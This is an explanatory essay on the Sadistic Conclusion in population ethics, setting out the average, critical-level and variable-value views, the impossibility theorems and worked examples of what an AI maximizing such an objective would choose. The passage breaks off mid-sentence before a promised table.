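# The Sadistic Conclusion as a hazard for AI systems that maximize a population objective

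## What the Sadistic Conclusion says and why it matters for a maximizer

The Sadistic Conclusion is a problem in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will ever live and how good their lives will be. In one example, ten people have lives worth 10 each, on a scale where 0 marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Somebody must add either 100 people with lives worth 1, which are poor but still worth living, or one person with a life worth −1, which is not worth living. If "better" means a higher average, adding the one bad life is better, because it lowers the average from 10 to 9, while adding the hundred poor lives lowers it to about 1.8. Sakamoto (2025) introduces the problem with this exact case in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*.

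In a philosophy seminar, such a verdict counts against the rule that produced it, and nobody has to act on it. But if a powerful AI system had that rule as its objective, could create minds, and always took the action its objective ranked highest, it might create a life of suffering. The minds need not be human. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) lists artificial welfare among the reasons to care about minds that run on computers. Would such a system create a life of suffering, and when? Would objectives that avoid the verdict be any safer?

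### Welfare and four ways of ranking populations

Welfare is a number that represents how good a whole life is for the one who lives it. A life with nothing good or bad in it has zero welfare. Lives above zero are worth living, and any life below zero counts as a suffering life, even one at −1 that involves no agony.

Theories of welfare disagree about where the zero level falls. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, gives the example of a life of a few happy days. A hedonist, for whom only pleasure and pain count, would call it worth living, but someone who thinks a good life needs friendship or achievement might not. Arrhenius doubts that the problems of population ethics depend on exactly where the zero level falls. Digital minds add to the difficulty because they might have few conscious experiences yet strong desires, and it can be hard to say where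 one subject ends and the next begins. Any formula that takes the number of lives and their level of welfare as inputs needs a way to determine both.

A population axiology is a rule that ranks populations of different sizes as better or worse. The populations in question include everyone who ever lives, as Greaves, in *Population axiology*, points out, and not only those alive at some moment. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, write most axiologies as a value function V, which assigns each population a number, so that population X is better than population Y exactly when V(X) is greater than V(Y). With n for the number of lives and M for their mean welfare, the four main candidates are:

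- The total view: V = n × M, the sum of everyone's welfare.
- The average view: V = M.
- The critical-level view: V = n × (M − c). Each life contributes its welfare minus a fixed critical level c, which defenders of the view set above zero.
- The variable-value view: V = g(n) × M, where g rises with the number of lives but ever more slowly, towards a ceiling.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a version of the variable-value view in which g(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + k^(n−1), with k between 0 and 1. As n increases, g approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − k). For small populations, g grows almost in proportion to n, so the view behaves like the total view. For large populations, g barely increases, so value depends almost entirely on average wellbeing.

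The opening example comes out as follows, with c = 2 and k = 0.9:

| Outcome | Total view | Average view | Critical-level view | Variable-value view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the ten lives at 10 as they are | 100 | 10 | 80 | 65.1 |
| Add 100 lives at 1 | 200 | 1.8 | −20 | 18.2 |
| Add one life at −1 | 99 | 9 | 77 | 61.8 |

Three of the four views rank the suffering life above the hundred lives worth living, for much the same reason. Each rule has a threshold below which an extra life lowers the value. On the total view the threshold is the zero level, so lives worth living always help and suffering lives always hurt. On the critical-level view it is the critical level, c. If c is 2, a life at 1 falls one unit short, so a hundred such lives lower the value by 100, whereas the suffering life falls three units short and lowers it by 3. On the average view the threshold is the existing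 average, and the zero level does not affect the ranking.

The result depends on the values of c and k. With c at 1 instead of 2, the critical-level view favours the hundred lives by 90 to 88, but this reverses once c exceeds about 1.02. With k at 0.99, the variable-value view also favours them, by about 122 to 94, because it still resembles the total view at this population size. A larger population would reverse that result. Arrhenius notes that for large populations Ng's rule has implications of this kind whatever the value of k.

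The ten original lives are the background population, meaning all past, present and future lives that a choice leaves unaffected. Their welfare can still change which option the average view favours. Suppose it were 1 instead of 10. Adding the hundred lives would then keep the average at 1, while adding the suffering life would lower it to about 0.8, so the average view would favour the hundred. On the total and critical-level views, changing the background population cannot reverse a comparison, because each life contributes a fixed amount regardless of who else exists. Tarsney and Thomas call such rules additive.

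### What the rival views were trying to avoid

Many philosophers reject the total view even though it never yields the Sadistic Conclusion. Their main reason is that it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. In Parfit's wording, quoted in Ryberg (2019), *Repugnant Conclusion*, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members have lives barely worth living. The same reasoning applies to small populations. Sakamoto compares ten lives at welfare level 10 with 101 lives at level 1, and the total view ranks the 101 lives higher because their total welfare is 101 rather than 100.

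The other three views avoid this. Averaging ranks the larger population as worse because the average falls from 10 to 1. With a critical level of 2, every life at 1 counts as a loss, so adding more of them makes the outcome worse. On Ng's rule with k = 0.9, any number of lives at 1 has a value below 10, while the ten excellent lives have a value of 65.

The first problem with this escape is that it violates the Mere Addition Principle, according to which adding lives of positive welfare does not make a population worse if nobody else is affected. In the table, the hundred extra lives make the population worse on every view except the total view. Greaves reports that many people are willing, on reflection, to give up the principle, though she finds it puzzling how the world could be worse for containing extra people who are glad to be alive and hurt no one.

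Far fewer people would give up its counterpart, the Negative Mere Addition Principle, on which adding lives of negative welfare, with no effect on others, makes a population worse. Arrhenius calls this uncontroversial. A critical-level view with c above zero satisfies the principle, since a life of negative welfare always falls below c. The average view violates it, because adding a person at −5 to a population of one person at −10 raises the average to −7.5. Parfit's illustration, which Arrhenius cites against both the average view and Ng's, is a hell in which tyrants torment nearly everyone and promise that any new children will suffer slightly less than the rest. The average view implies that the children ought to be born.

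### The definition and a stronger version of it

Arrhenius coined the name "Sadistic Conclusion" for the claim that, when one adds people without affecting the welfare of those already there, "it can be better to add people with negative welfare rather than positive welfare". Formally, a rule implies the conclusion if there is even one combination of a starting population, a group with positive welfare and a group with negative welfare for which adding the negative group gives the better result. The starting population may be empty. A critical-level view with the level set at 2 implies the conclusion even then, because one life at −1 scores −3 and a hundred lives at 1 score −100. The average view implies it only when somebody already exists, since a population made up only of positive lives always has a higher average than one made up only of negative lives.

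The Sadistic Conclusion arises only when the two groups differ in size. If both contain the same number of people, all four views rank the group with positive welfare higher. The verdict therefore always involves a trade-off between the number of added lives and their quality, which some people will find less shocking than the name suggests. Sakamoto concedes that a ban on the Sadistic Conclusion may look too strong, since it forbids ranking one slightly negative life above an enormous number of barely positive ones. He adds that his main results still hold if the ban covers only groups that differ in size by at most one person.

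The definition compares two additions and does not claim that adding suffering is good. On all four views in the table, leaving the ten lives alone is better than adding the suffering life. A post on Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, describes the suffering life as the "least bad option" and objects that the word "sadistic" suggests somebody enjoying the pain. The post also points out that the verdict arises only if helping the victim is impossible. That is right for the views in the table, because on each of them raising the one life from −1 to 0 is an improvement. *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics* makes the related argument that the conclusion may threaten critical-level views less than it appears to. These replies are a fair defence of people who hold such views, but they are less reassuring about a machine, because a suffering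 life is no better for the one who lives it when it was created as the least bad option.

The AI literature also uses the name for a stronger claim. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) restates Arrhenius's theorem that every complete ranking of populations has at least one of several such defects. In his informal list, the Sadistic Conclusion starts from a population of very happy people and holds that, for any sufficiently large addition of people with positive welfare, adding some small number of "horribly tortured people" would be preferable. Arrhenius's definition requires only one case, rather than every sufficiently large addition, and a welfare of −1 is enough to satisfy it, so the suffering need not be extreme.

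A rule can imply what Arrhenius described without implying what Eckersley described. On a critical-level view, adding people above the critical level is an improvement, and adding tortured people could never be better. Even the average view fits Eckersley's version only with qualifications. It counts adding people happier than the existing average as an improvement, so his footnote on the average view refers to additions just below the original level. The size of the starting population also matters. If ten people live at 10, no number of new lives at 9.9 can pull the average below 9.9, while a single life at −100 pulls it down to 0. If 2,000 people live at 10, adding 3,000 lives at 9.9 lowers the average to 9.94, while adding one life at −100 lowers it only to about 9.945. The average view can therefore rank adding a tortured person above adding thousands of excellent lives, but not for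 every happy starting population. The name Sadistic Conclusion properly belongs to Arrhenius's definition, and the stronger claim is better called Eckersley's version.

Arrhenius's Strong Sadistic Conclusion, which differs from Eckersley's strengthened form, holds that for any population of suffering lives, however terrible, there is a population of lives worth living whose existence would be worse. Critical-level views imply it. If the critical level c is 2, a million lives at −100 have a value of −102 million, and any population of more than 102 million lives at 1 ranks below them.

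### From a ranking to an action

An axiology ranks outcomes from better to worse, but it does not by itself determine what anyone ought to do. Greaves points out that maximizing the good may not be the right account of how moral obligation relates to the ranking. Someone may accept the ranking and still hold that certain acts are forbidden, or that people are free to put their own projects first. A person who accepted the average view could therefore refuse to create a suffering life without contradicting it.

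A maximizer takes whichever available option its objective ranks highest, so any limit on what it does has to come from the objective or from the options. The outcomes it can bring about therefore matter as much as how it ranks them. If an average maximizer can choose only between the two additions in the opening example, it creates the suffering life. If it can also leave the ten people alone, it does that. If it can also add one person at 12, it does that instead, since the average rises to about 10.2. Its objective is the same in all three cases. In Parfit's hell, by contrast, an average maximizer would add suffering lives even if it had the option of adding nobody, because adding them raises the average. Proving that an objective implies the Sadistic Conclusion is therefore not enough to show that anyone would suffer, which also depends on the system's situation.

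No developer is publicly known to have given an AI system a population axiology as its objective, but work on AI safety has discussed the subject. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019), a paper on the goals of artificial general intelligence, uses the Repugnant Conclusion to illustrate how a total-welfare objective can clash with ethical intuition. Eckersley considers a wider range of systems, including autonomous weapons, risk scores in criminal justice, software that allocates doctors' time, and open-ended AI that acts without its designers' input. He accepts that the stakes are much lower now than they would be for a very capable system, but he thinks the same tensions already exist in decisions made by bureaucracies and their software. He also thinks these problems can arise without an engineer writing down a formula. If a system learns its objective from people's comparisons,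 and that objective is a complete ranking of outcomes, the theorems apply to it too.

The question about AI is therefore what a capable system would do if its objective, written or learned, ranked populations in one of these ways.

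## Proofs: which objectives imply the verdict, and what avoiding it costs

Whether an objective implies the Sadistic Conclusion depends only on its formula, so one worked example can prove that it does, and a single proof can cover a whole family of formulas.

### Three comparisons in numbers

In Sakamoto's example, the average view ranks adding one life at −1 above adding a hundred at 1. Two lives at 1 would be enough to produce this ranking, because adding them to the ten people at 10 lowers the average to 8.5, while adding the life at −1 lowers it only to 9. The suffering life could also be much worse. Adding one life at −79 still ranks above adding the hundred at 1, with an average of 1.91 against 1.82, and the two options tie at −80.

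The average view does limit how bad a suffering life can be and still rank above adding lives worth living, and the limit depends on who else exists. Adding lives worth living to a happy population always leaves the average above zero. Adding one suffering life bad enough to cancel everyone else's welfare brings the average to zero or lower, so it ranks below every addition of lives worth living. With ten people at welfare 10, the limit is −100. With a billion people at 10, it is −10 billion, which excludes almost no suffering life.

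For the critical-level view, set the critical level c at 5. Ten lives at 1 each fall 4 short, for a total of −40. One life at −20 falls 25 short and counts as −25, so it ranks higher. Seven lives at 1 would be enough to rank below it. The zero level doesn't affect the result, because the formula depends only on how far each life falls below 5.

Arrhenius points out that a critical-level view can also rank a smaller population above a larger one in which everyone is better off than anyone in the smaller. With c at 5, ten people at welfare 1 count as −40 and a hundred people at welfare 2 count as −300, even though the hundred have higher total and average welfare. In his illustration, a population could stay childless or have children whose lives would be better than its own and whose arrival would also improve the parents' lives, and a critical-level view can rank the childless future higher.

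Ng's variable-value view multiplies average welfare by a factor g(n) = 1 + k + … + kⁿ⁻¹, where n is the population size. Arrhenius sets k at 0.9 and starts with one person at welfare 100. Adding two people at 1 gives an average of 34 and a factor of 2.71 (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), for a value of about 92. Adding one person at −1 instead gives an average of 49.5 and a factor of 1.9, for a value of about 94, so the view again ranks adding the suffering life higher.

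Writing Ng's value as total welfare multiplied by g(n)/n makes the reason clearer. That multiplier shrinks as the population grows, from 1 for one person to 0.95 for two and about 0.90 for three. Adding the third person therefore reduces the weight on the first person's 100 units, and the resulting loss exceeds the gain from the extra welfare. Larger additions lower the value further. Adding ten people at 1 would bring it down to 68.6, while adding a single life at −27 would leave it higher, at about 69.4.

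Ng accepts that his rule counts some lives worth living as a loss. He recommends a k close to 1, so that this happens only when the newcomers are much worse off than everyone else or the population is already very large. But such a k also makes the rule behave like the total view up to larger population sizes, and Arrhenius points out that this brings back conclusions much like the Repugnant Conclusion.

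### Why critical-level views set no limit on severity

Critical-level views imply Arrhenius's Strong Sadistic Conclusion: for any population of suffering lives, however terrible, some population of lives worth living ranks below it. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic.

If m people live at −s, each falls s + c short of the critical level c, so together they count as −m(s + c). If n people live at a positive level v below c, each falls c − v short, so together they count as −n(c − v). The n people have lives worth living, but they rank below the m people when n exceeds m(s + c)/(c − v), which is always finite.

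Making the suffering ten times worse raises the required number roughly tenfold, but the number always stays finite. The average view and Ng's rule don't have this implication, because both rank any population of only positive lives above any population of only negative ones.

The arithmetic assumes that populations can be arbitrarily large. Arrhenius's doctoral dissertation, *Future Generations* (2000), calls this the No-Limit Assumption: for any possible population at a given welfare level, a larger one at the same level is also possible. Arrhenius raises it because the total view needs it to imply the Repugnant Conclusion, but the Strong Sadistic Conclusion needs it too. Suppose that at most a trillion people could ever live. With c at 5, no population of lives worth living could then count as low as −5 trillion. A billion lives at −5,000 count as −5.005 trillion, so they would rank below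 every such population. There would then be an enormous but finite limit on how much suffering could rank above lives worth living, and it would come from facts about the world, not from the formula.

### Counting some good lives as a loss is enough

All three rules violate the Mere Addition Principle, since on each of them some lives worth living lower the value of the population they join. Philosophers tend to treat this as a smaller fault than the Sadistic Conclusion, but Franz and Spears (2020), in *Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion*, prove that the two go together. Any ranking that violates Mere Addition also implies the Sadistic Conclusion, provided that it meets four conditions:

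- Social Order: the ranking compares every pair of populations, and it is transitive, meaning that whenever X ranks no lower than Y, and Y no lower than Z, X also ranks no lower than Z.
- Continuity: a small enough change in people's welfare never reverses a strict ranking.
- Pareto: between populations of the same size, one is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody.
- Consistent Expansion: if adding some number of lives at a given level makes a population worse, then adding some larger number at that level makes it worse still.

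The proof starts from a violation of Mere Addition and derives the Sadistic Conclusion in four steps. The numbers in brackets come from a critical-level view with c = 5.

1. Take a population that gets worse when one person with a positive life joins it. (A life at 1 counts as −4.)
2. Lower the newcomer's welfare to zero. By Pareto the result is worse again, so adding one life at zero is also a loss. (It counts as −5.)
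3. Add more lives at zero. By Consistent Expansion, some larger number of them is a greater loss than one. (Two count as −10.)
4. Move the single life slightly below zero and the larger group slightly above it. By Continuity, a small enough move leaves the ranking as it was. (One life at −0.1 counts as −5.1, and two at 0.1 count as −9.8.)

If adding one life at exactly zero welfare is a loss, and adding several is a greater loss, the difference between the losses means that the single life can be made slightly bad and the others slightly good without changing which addition ranks higher. The objective then ranks adding one life of negative welfare above adding several lives of positive welfare.

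The case that the proof guarantees may be very mild. An objective meets the definition if it prefers adding one life at −0.1 to adding two lives at 0.1, and a far smaller gap would also suffice. As with the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, one has to check the objective's formula to find out whether it ranks severe suffering above good lives.

Franz and Spears wanted a proof that also covers rules that weight lives by rank, which an earlier theorem left out. One such rule is rank-discounted utilitarianism, proposed by the economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber, which gives the worst-off life full weight and each successively better-off life a little less. This priority for the worst off does not prevent the verdict. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ten people at 10, adding a hundred lives at 1 gives a value of about 10, because the added lives receive nearly all the weight. Adding one life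 at −1 instead gives about 57.6, so the rule ranks that addition higher.

The converse, that a ranking which satisfies Mere Addition avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, depends on Negative Expansion. This weaker form of the Negative Mere Addition Principle requires only that adding suffering lives never makes a population better. By Mere Addition, a population with good lives added is at least as good as the original. By Negative Expansion, the original is at least as good as the same population with suffering lives added. By transitivity, adding the good lives is at least as good as adding the suffering ones.

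The average view and Ng's rule violate Negative Expansion, but they also violate Mere Addition, so the converse doesn't apply to them. That leaves rules that satisfy Mere Addition but count some suffering lives as a gain. Franz and Spears know of nobody who defends such a rule, but one simple example is a critical-level view with c below zero. If c is −5, a life at −1 counts as +4, so adding ten such lives (+40) ranks above adding one life at 1 (+6).

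No one would choose that objective for an AI system, but a designer could end up with it by mistake. The total view is a critical-level view with c set to zero. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022) note in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, citing earlier work, that zero is the only critical level that avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. If a system adds up welfare on a scale whose zero point is 5 units too high, it will rank populations exactly as a critical-level view with c at 5 does. If the zero point is 5 units too low, the system will count mild suffering as a gain. Theories of welfare put the zero level in different places, so a designer who intends the total view cannot be sure of getting it.

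Maximin, the rule that ranks populations by their worst-off member, is the exception to the link between the two principles. It violates Mere Addition, because adding one person at 1 to ten people at 10 lowers the minimum from 10 to 1. Adding more people at 1 doesn't lower it further, so Consistent Expansion fails and the proof cannot get past its third step. Adding any number of lives at 1 to the original ten gives a minimum of 1, while adding a life at −1 gives a minimum of −1, so maximin ranks adding the good lives higher. If someone already lives at −50, the two additions tie.

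Maximin also violates Pareto, because an improvement for anyone except the worst off leaves the minimum unchanged. Sakamoto sets the rule aside largely for that reason.

### The pull towards the Repugnant Conclusion

Ng showed in 1989 why many philosophers have not kept Mere Addition, even though keeping it is the obvious remedy. If we add 990 people at 1 to ten people at 10, Mere Addition implies that the result is no worse. A population of a thousand people who all live at 1.1 has a higher total (1,100 instead of 1,090), a higher average, and perfect equality, so it is hard to deny that it is better than the unequal population of the same size. It follows that a thousand lives at 1.1 are better than ten lives at 10. The same steps imply that for any population of excellent lives, there is a better one whose members have lives barely worth living.

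Franz and Spears combine this argument with their own. Economists have not been willing to rank an unequal population with a lower average above an equal one of the same size, so in practice the choice is between the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion. They quote the economist Walter Bossert, who accepts the Sadistic Conclusion and says that, for someone who believes in a positive critical level, the competing additions "are not very attractive to begin with". This is a reasonable point about a ranking, but it is less help when somebody has to make one of the additions.

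Bossert and his co-authors derive the same conflict without assuming Consistent Expansion. They consider rules that value n lives, all at level a, as f(n) × (a − γ), where γ is a reference level and f never falls as n rises. The total, average, critical-level and variable-value views all have this form. Because the formula covers only populations whose members are equally well off, Bossert and colleagues add a "limit property", under which inequality among the original people ceases to matter as more and more people join at a single level. Every rule of this kind that has the limit property and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

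When γ is positive, the proof starts with a background population with so many people above γ that one suffering life hardly affects the overall value. Adding enough people between zero and γ instead of the suffering life lowers the whole population's value below what it would be if everyone lived at γ, so adding the suffering life ranks higher. When γ is zero or negative, a rule can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only if f has a ceiling. If the background population is large enough to bring f close to that ceiling, adding more people raises f very little, and a large group of mediocre lives lowers the value more than one bad life does.

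The theorem also covers rules that don't look like averaging, such as ranking populations by their median welfare. Suppose that three people have welfare 10. Adding one person at −1,000 leaves the median at 10, while adding four people at 1 lowers it to 1. With f held constant, adding the one tortured person ranks above adding the four people at 1, however severe the torture.

Some maximin rules and a rule devised by the philosopher Theodore Sider lack the limit property and avoid both conclusions. Arrhenius's 2000 theorem shows what they give up to do so.

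### Arrhenius's theorem

The theorem concerns rankings of all logically possible populations that are complete, transitive and based only on welfare. Arrhenius lists three principles that such a ranking should satisfy:

- Dominance: if two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the better-off population is better.
- Addition: if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than those already there, it is at least as bad to add a greater number of people who are worse off still.
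- Minimal Non-Extreme Priority: there is some number of excellent lives large enough that adding them together with one slightly negative life is at least as good as adding the same total number of lives barely worth living.

The ranking should also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion and the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. The last of these is that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare. Arrhenius proves that no ranking can meet all six conditions.

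Let excellent lives be at 100, lives barely worth living at levels from 1 to 4, and a slightly negative life at −1. A ranking that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion must have some excellent population that is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. Suppose ten people at 100 are enough. Under the priority principle, some number of excellent lives can make up for one slightly negative life. Suppose five are enough. A ranking that needed larger numbers would run into the same contradiction with larger populations.

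Before the main argument, Arrhenius shows that adding six people at 4 to the ten excellent lives is at least as good as adding 1,505 people at 3. The ten excellent lives alone are at least as good as 1,515 lives at 4, since denying this would risk the Repugnant Conclusion. Those 1,515 lives are in turn at least as good as the ten excellent lives together with 1,505 lives at 3, because that population is the same size but less equal, and its average is only 3.64. So adding the 1,505 people to the ten is no improvement. If adding the six people at 4 is not bad, then it is at least as good as adding the 1,505. If it is bad, the Addition principle makes adding the 1,505 at least as bad.

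The main argument compares five populations:

- A: 1,515 people at 2.
- B: 15 people at 100 and 1,500 at 1.
- C: 15 people at 100 and one at −1.
- D: 10 people at 100 and six at 4.
- E: 10 people at 100 and 1,505 at 3.

The conditions then force these comparisons:

1. A is at least as good as B. The two are the same size, everyone in A is equal, and A's average is 2 while B's is 1.98. Ranking B higher would be an instance of the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion.
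2. B is at least as good as C. They share 15 excellent lives, to which B adds lives worth living and C adds a suffering life. Ranking C higher would be an instance of the Sadistic Conclusion.
3. C is at least as good as D. They share ten excellent lives. C adds five more and one life at −1, while D adds six lives at 4, so the priority principle applies.
4. D is at least as good as E, by the preliminary argument.
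5. E is better than A. Both contain 1,515 people, and everyone in E is at 3 or higher while everyone in A is at 2, so Dominance applies.

The first four comparisons imply that A is at least as good as E, which contradicts the fifth, that E is better than A. Eckersley describes such theorems as cycles of world states in which the principles require each state to be better than the next.

Any rule that gives each population a number has to violate at least one comparison in the cycle. To satisfy them all, the values would have to stay level or fall at each step from A to E, yet E's value would have to be higher than A's. The table shows the values of the five populations under six rules, with c = 5 and with k = 0.9 for both Ng's rule and Sider's.

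| Population | Total | Average | Critical-level | Ng | Sider | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1,515 at 2 | 3,030 | 2.00 | −4,545 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 2 |
| B: 15 at 100, 1,500 at 1 | 3,000 | 1.98 | −4,575 | 19.8 | 796.2 | 1 |
| C: 15 at 100, one at −1 | 1,499 | 93.7 | 1,419 | 763.3 | 793.1 | −1 |
| D: 10 at 100, six at 4 | 1,024 | 64.0 | 944 | 521.4 | 657.9 | 4 |
| E: 10 at 100, 1,505 at 3 | 5,515 | 3.64 | −2,060 | 36.4 | 661.8 | 3 |

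The total view fails between D and E because it accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. The 1,515 lives at 4 in the preliminary argument have a total welfare of 6,060, compared with 1,000 for the ten excellent lives. The average view, the critical-level view and Ng's rule all fail between B and C, where they rank one suffering life above 1,500 lives worth living.

Maximin fails between C and D. Under maximin, a single life at −1 outweighs any number of excellent lives, which violates the priority principle. A system that maximized the welfare of the worst-off life would give up any amount of good for everyone else to spare one person a slightly negative life.

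Sider's rule gives full weight to the best of the good lives, a weight of k to the next best, k² to the one after that, and so on. It weights suffering lives the same way, starting from the worst. The rule implies the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, which is why it ranks B so far above A and also E slightly above D. For example, with k at 0.9, two people at 100 count as 190, while one at 110 and one at 89 count as 190.1, although the unequal pair has less total welfare. Sider did not advocate the rule, because of results like this.

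Sider's rule has another defect that matters more for a maximizer. Arrhenius credits the argument to the philosopher Krister Bykvist. Suppose a hundred people all live at −100, and we can add two more, one at 1 and one at −100. The new good life is the only one with positive welfare, so it counts in full. The new terrible life comes after a hundred equally terrible ones and counts as only about −0.003. The rule therefore ranks adding the pair above adding nobody. A system that maximized it would create a life of severe suffering to get one barely worth living, even though its objective never implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

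### Ways out of the theorem

The proof assumes completeness. If some populations are incomparable, a ranking can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without placing any excellent population at least as high as every population of barely good lives, however large, and the preliminary argument fails at its first step. Arrhenius acknowledges this but doubts that it helps much. He asks what would make an excellent population incomparable with a barely good one if welfare is all that counts and can be compared between people. Another value, such as liberty, might do so, but the contradiction returns if we restrict the argument to populations that are equal in liberty.

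Others have looked at transitivity, which the argument uses to join the comparisons. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, encoded Parfit's paradox about the Repugnant Conclusion in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks logical proofs. They suggest that one could weaken transitivity without abandoning it. They did not encode Arrhenius's six conditions above, so their work doesn't show whether the same repair would satisfy them.

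A system whose objective gives every population a number and ranks populations by those numbers cannot avoid the verdict by giving up completeness or transitivity. Any two numbers can be compared, and "greater than" is transitive, so the ranking is complete and transitive. The designer can only choose which of the six conditions to violate. Sakamoto's rules that avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions must violate one of the other conditions.

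The total view escapes the theorem of 2000 by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, but difficulties remain. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) proves a later theorem that replaces the requirement to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion with a weaker condition.

### From the proofs to behaviour

A proof that an objective implies the Sadistic Conclusion shows that the system would create suffering lives in some logically possible choice. It cannot show that the system will ever face such a choice, or that it will have no better option when it does. In both the critical-level example and Arrhenius's example of Ng's rule, the system would add nobody if it could. In the first, adding nobody counts as 0, and the two additions count as −25 and −40. In the second, adding nobody to the one existing person has a value of 100, and the two additions have values of 94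 and 92.

Negative Expansion is therefore a better guide to behaviour here than the Sadistic Conclusion. An objective that satisfies it never ranks adding only suffering lives above adding nobody. A critical-level view with c above zero satisfies it strictly, so a system maximizing that view would create suffering lives on their own only when it could not leave the population unchanged. However, the condition does not rule out mixed additions. Sider's rule also satisfies Negative Expansion but still recommends adding the pair in Bykvist's example, because the suffering life comes with a good one.

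## Models of choice: when a critical-level maximizer would create suffering lives

A critical-level maximizer may be unable to leave the population unchanged, or the lives it creates may affect other people. The invented examples below show what it would do in such cases, with c set at 10 unless stated otherwise.

### Two losses and a free choice

With c at 10, a life at 1 counts as −9 and a life at −50 counts as −60. Seven lives at 1 count as −63, so adding the one suffering life ranks higher, which is an instance of the Sadistic Conclusion. With more options open, the ranking might be:

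| Option | Change in value |
|---|---|
| Add one life at 12 | +2 |
| Add nobody | 0 |
| Add one life at 1 | −9 |
| Add one life at −50 | −60 |
| Add seven lives at 1 | −63 |

The suffering life comes fourth of the five. The system would create it only if every option above it were unavailable.

Walter Bossert's reply to the Sadistic Conclusion, which Franz and Spears quote, rests on the point that both additions are unattractive from the start. Cato and Ishida (2022), in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*, likewise find it more natural to call the smaller, suffering population "morally less bad" than better. On their account, a life between zero and c is good for the person who lives it but makes the world worse from an impersonal standpoint.

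Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, give two further reasons for accepting the verdict. First, on this view, raising everybody in a suffering population to some positive level below c is an improvement, but each person then added at that level is a loss. With enough additions, the enlarged population ranks below the original suffering one. Since the view already implies that such additions are bad, Blackorby and colleagues see no further problem in this result. Second, if some feasible population has an average above c, anyone following the view will choose one that does, so the ranking of populations made up entirely of suffering or mediocre lives never affects the choice.

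This second reason depends on how Blackorby and colleagues define the Sadistic Conclusion. They compare whole populations in which everyone has negative welfare with whole populations in which everyone has positive welfare, whereas Arrhenius compares additions to an existing population. Suppose that a thousand people live at 50, for a total value of 40,000, and the system can only add the life at −50 or the seven lives at 1. Adding the suffering life brings the value to 39,940, and adding the seven lives brings it to 39,937. The system therefore creates the suffering life, even though average welfare stays above 49 in both cases, far above c. Blackorby and colleagues also devised a restricted critical-level view that avoids the conclusion as they define it. It would make the same choice here, because it follows the ordinary critical-level view whenever the average is above c.

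Stuart Armstrong offered a related defence in a 2014 post, which *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics* (Subramanian 2023) quotes and develops. Suppose it is bad to create a large underclass of people whose lives are limited and miserable but just worth living. Then there must be other outcomes that are bad but not quite as bad, and creating one victim slightly below the zero level may be one of them. On this reading, the Sadistic Conclusion adds nothing to the already disputed claim that creating the underclass is bad. Subramanian adds that anyone who finds the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant already objects to endorsing lives barely worth living, and can hardly object to a view for not endorsing them. He thinks the comparison between a few victims and a large underclass should depend on the size of each group and how badly off its members are.

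This defence is persuasive for a victim just below zero but harder to accept for a life at −50, and critical-level views set no limit on how bad the preferred lives can be. The defence also assumes that lives below c are poor, which depends on where c lies. Blackorby and colleagues illustrate their view with a critical level of 30, which ranks one person at −30 above four people at 10. People may react to this example very differently depending on whether they take a life at 10 to be miserable or merely modest.

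Subramanian proposes a compromise between two thresholds, a lower one above which a life is better than barely worth living and a higher one above which it is decent. Giving the two equal weight puts the critical level, c, halfway between them, so thresholds of 4 and 10 would make c 7. A life at −50 would then count as −57 and a life at 1 as −6, so the suffering life would outrank ten lives at 1 but would no longer outrank seven, as it does when c is 10. The compromise raises the number of good lives needed for this result, but a maximizer would still choose the suffering life over a large enough number of lives at 1.

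### When the system has to add somebody

If the only options are the life at −50 and the seven lives at 1, the system creates the suffering life, which is consistent with both defences. The system faces this choice only if it cannot leave the population unchanged, give the new people better lives, or create fewer than seven of them, since six lives at 1 count as −54, which is better than the suffering life's −60.

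A promise to create somebody would not by itself lead a critical-level maximizer to create a suffering life. Its objective counts only welfare, so it would break the promise unless doing so made people worse off. If breaking it would reduce other people's welfare by 70 units, adding nobody would count as −70, and creating the suffering life would score higher than either adding nobody or adding the lives that are worth living but fall below the critical level.

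A deadline could more directly remove the option of starting no new minds. A facility might be about to start running them, leaving the system time only to choose between two settings. A capable system that foresaw this would act early to keep the option open, so the case requires that it learned of the deadline late or had no control until then.

Designers might also remove the option on purpose. With c at 10, the view ranks a future in which everybody lives at 9 below a future with no people, and a designer who noticed this might add a rule that there must always be a next generation. If the rule also fixes the size of that generation, it cannot lead to the Sadistic Conclusion, because the view always ranks populations of equal size by their welfare. If the rule leaves the size open, the system would choose the smallest loss, normally very few people living as well as possible. It would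 create suffering lives only if small groups had to be worse off than large ones.

Loneliness could lead a critical-level maximizer to create a suffering life. Suppose a remote research station needs minds to run it, and only two designs are workable. One uses a single mind, which would live in isolation at a welfare level of −50. The other uses seven minds, which would keep one another company and each live at 1. If the critical level is 10 and a rule requires the system to staff the station, it chooses the single mind, because that lowers its objective by 60 instead of 63.

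The system would make the same choice without any such rule if the station were useful enough. Suppose that the station's work would add 100 units of welfare to the lives of people elsewhere, whichever crew did it:

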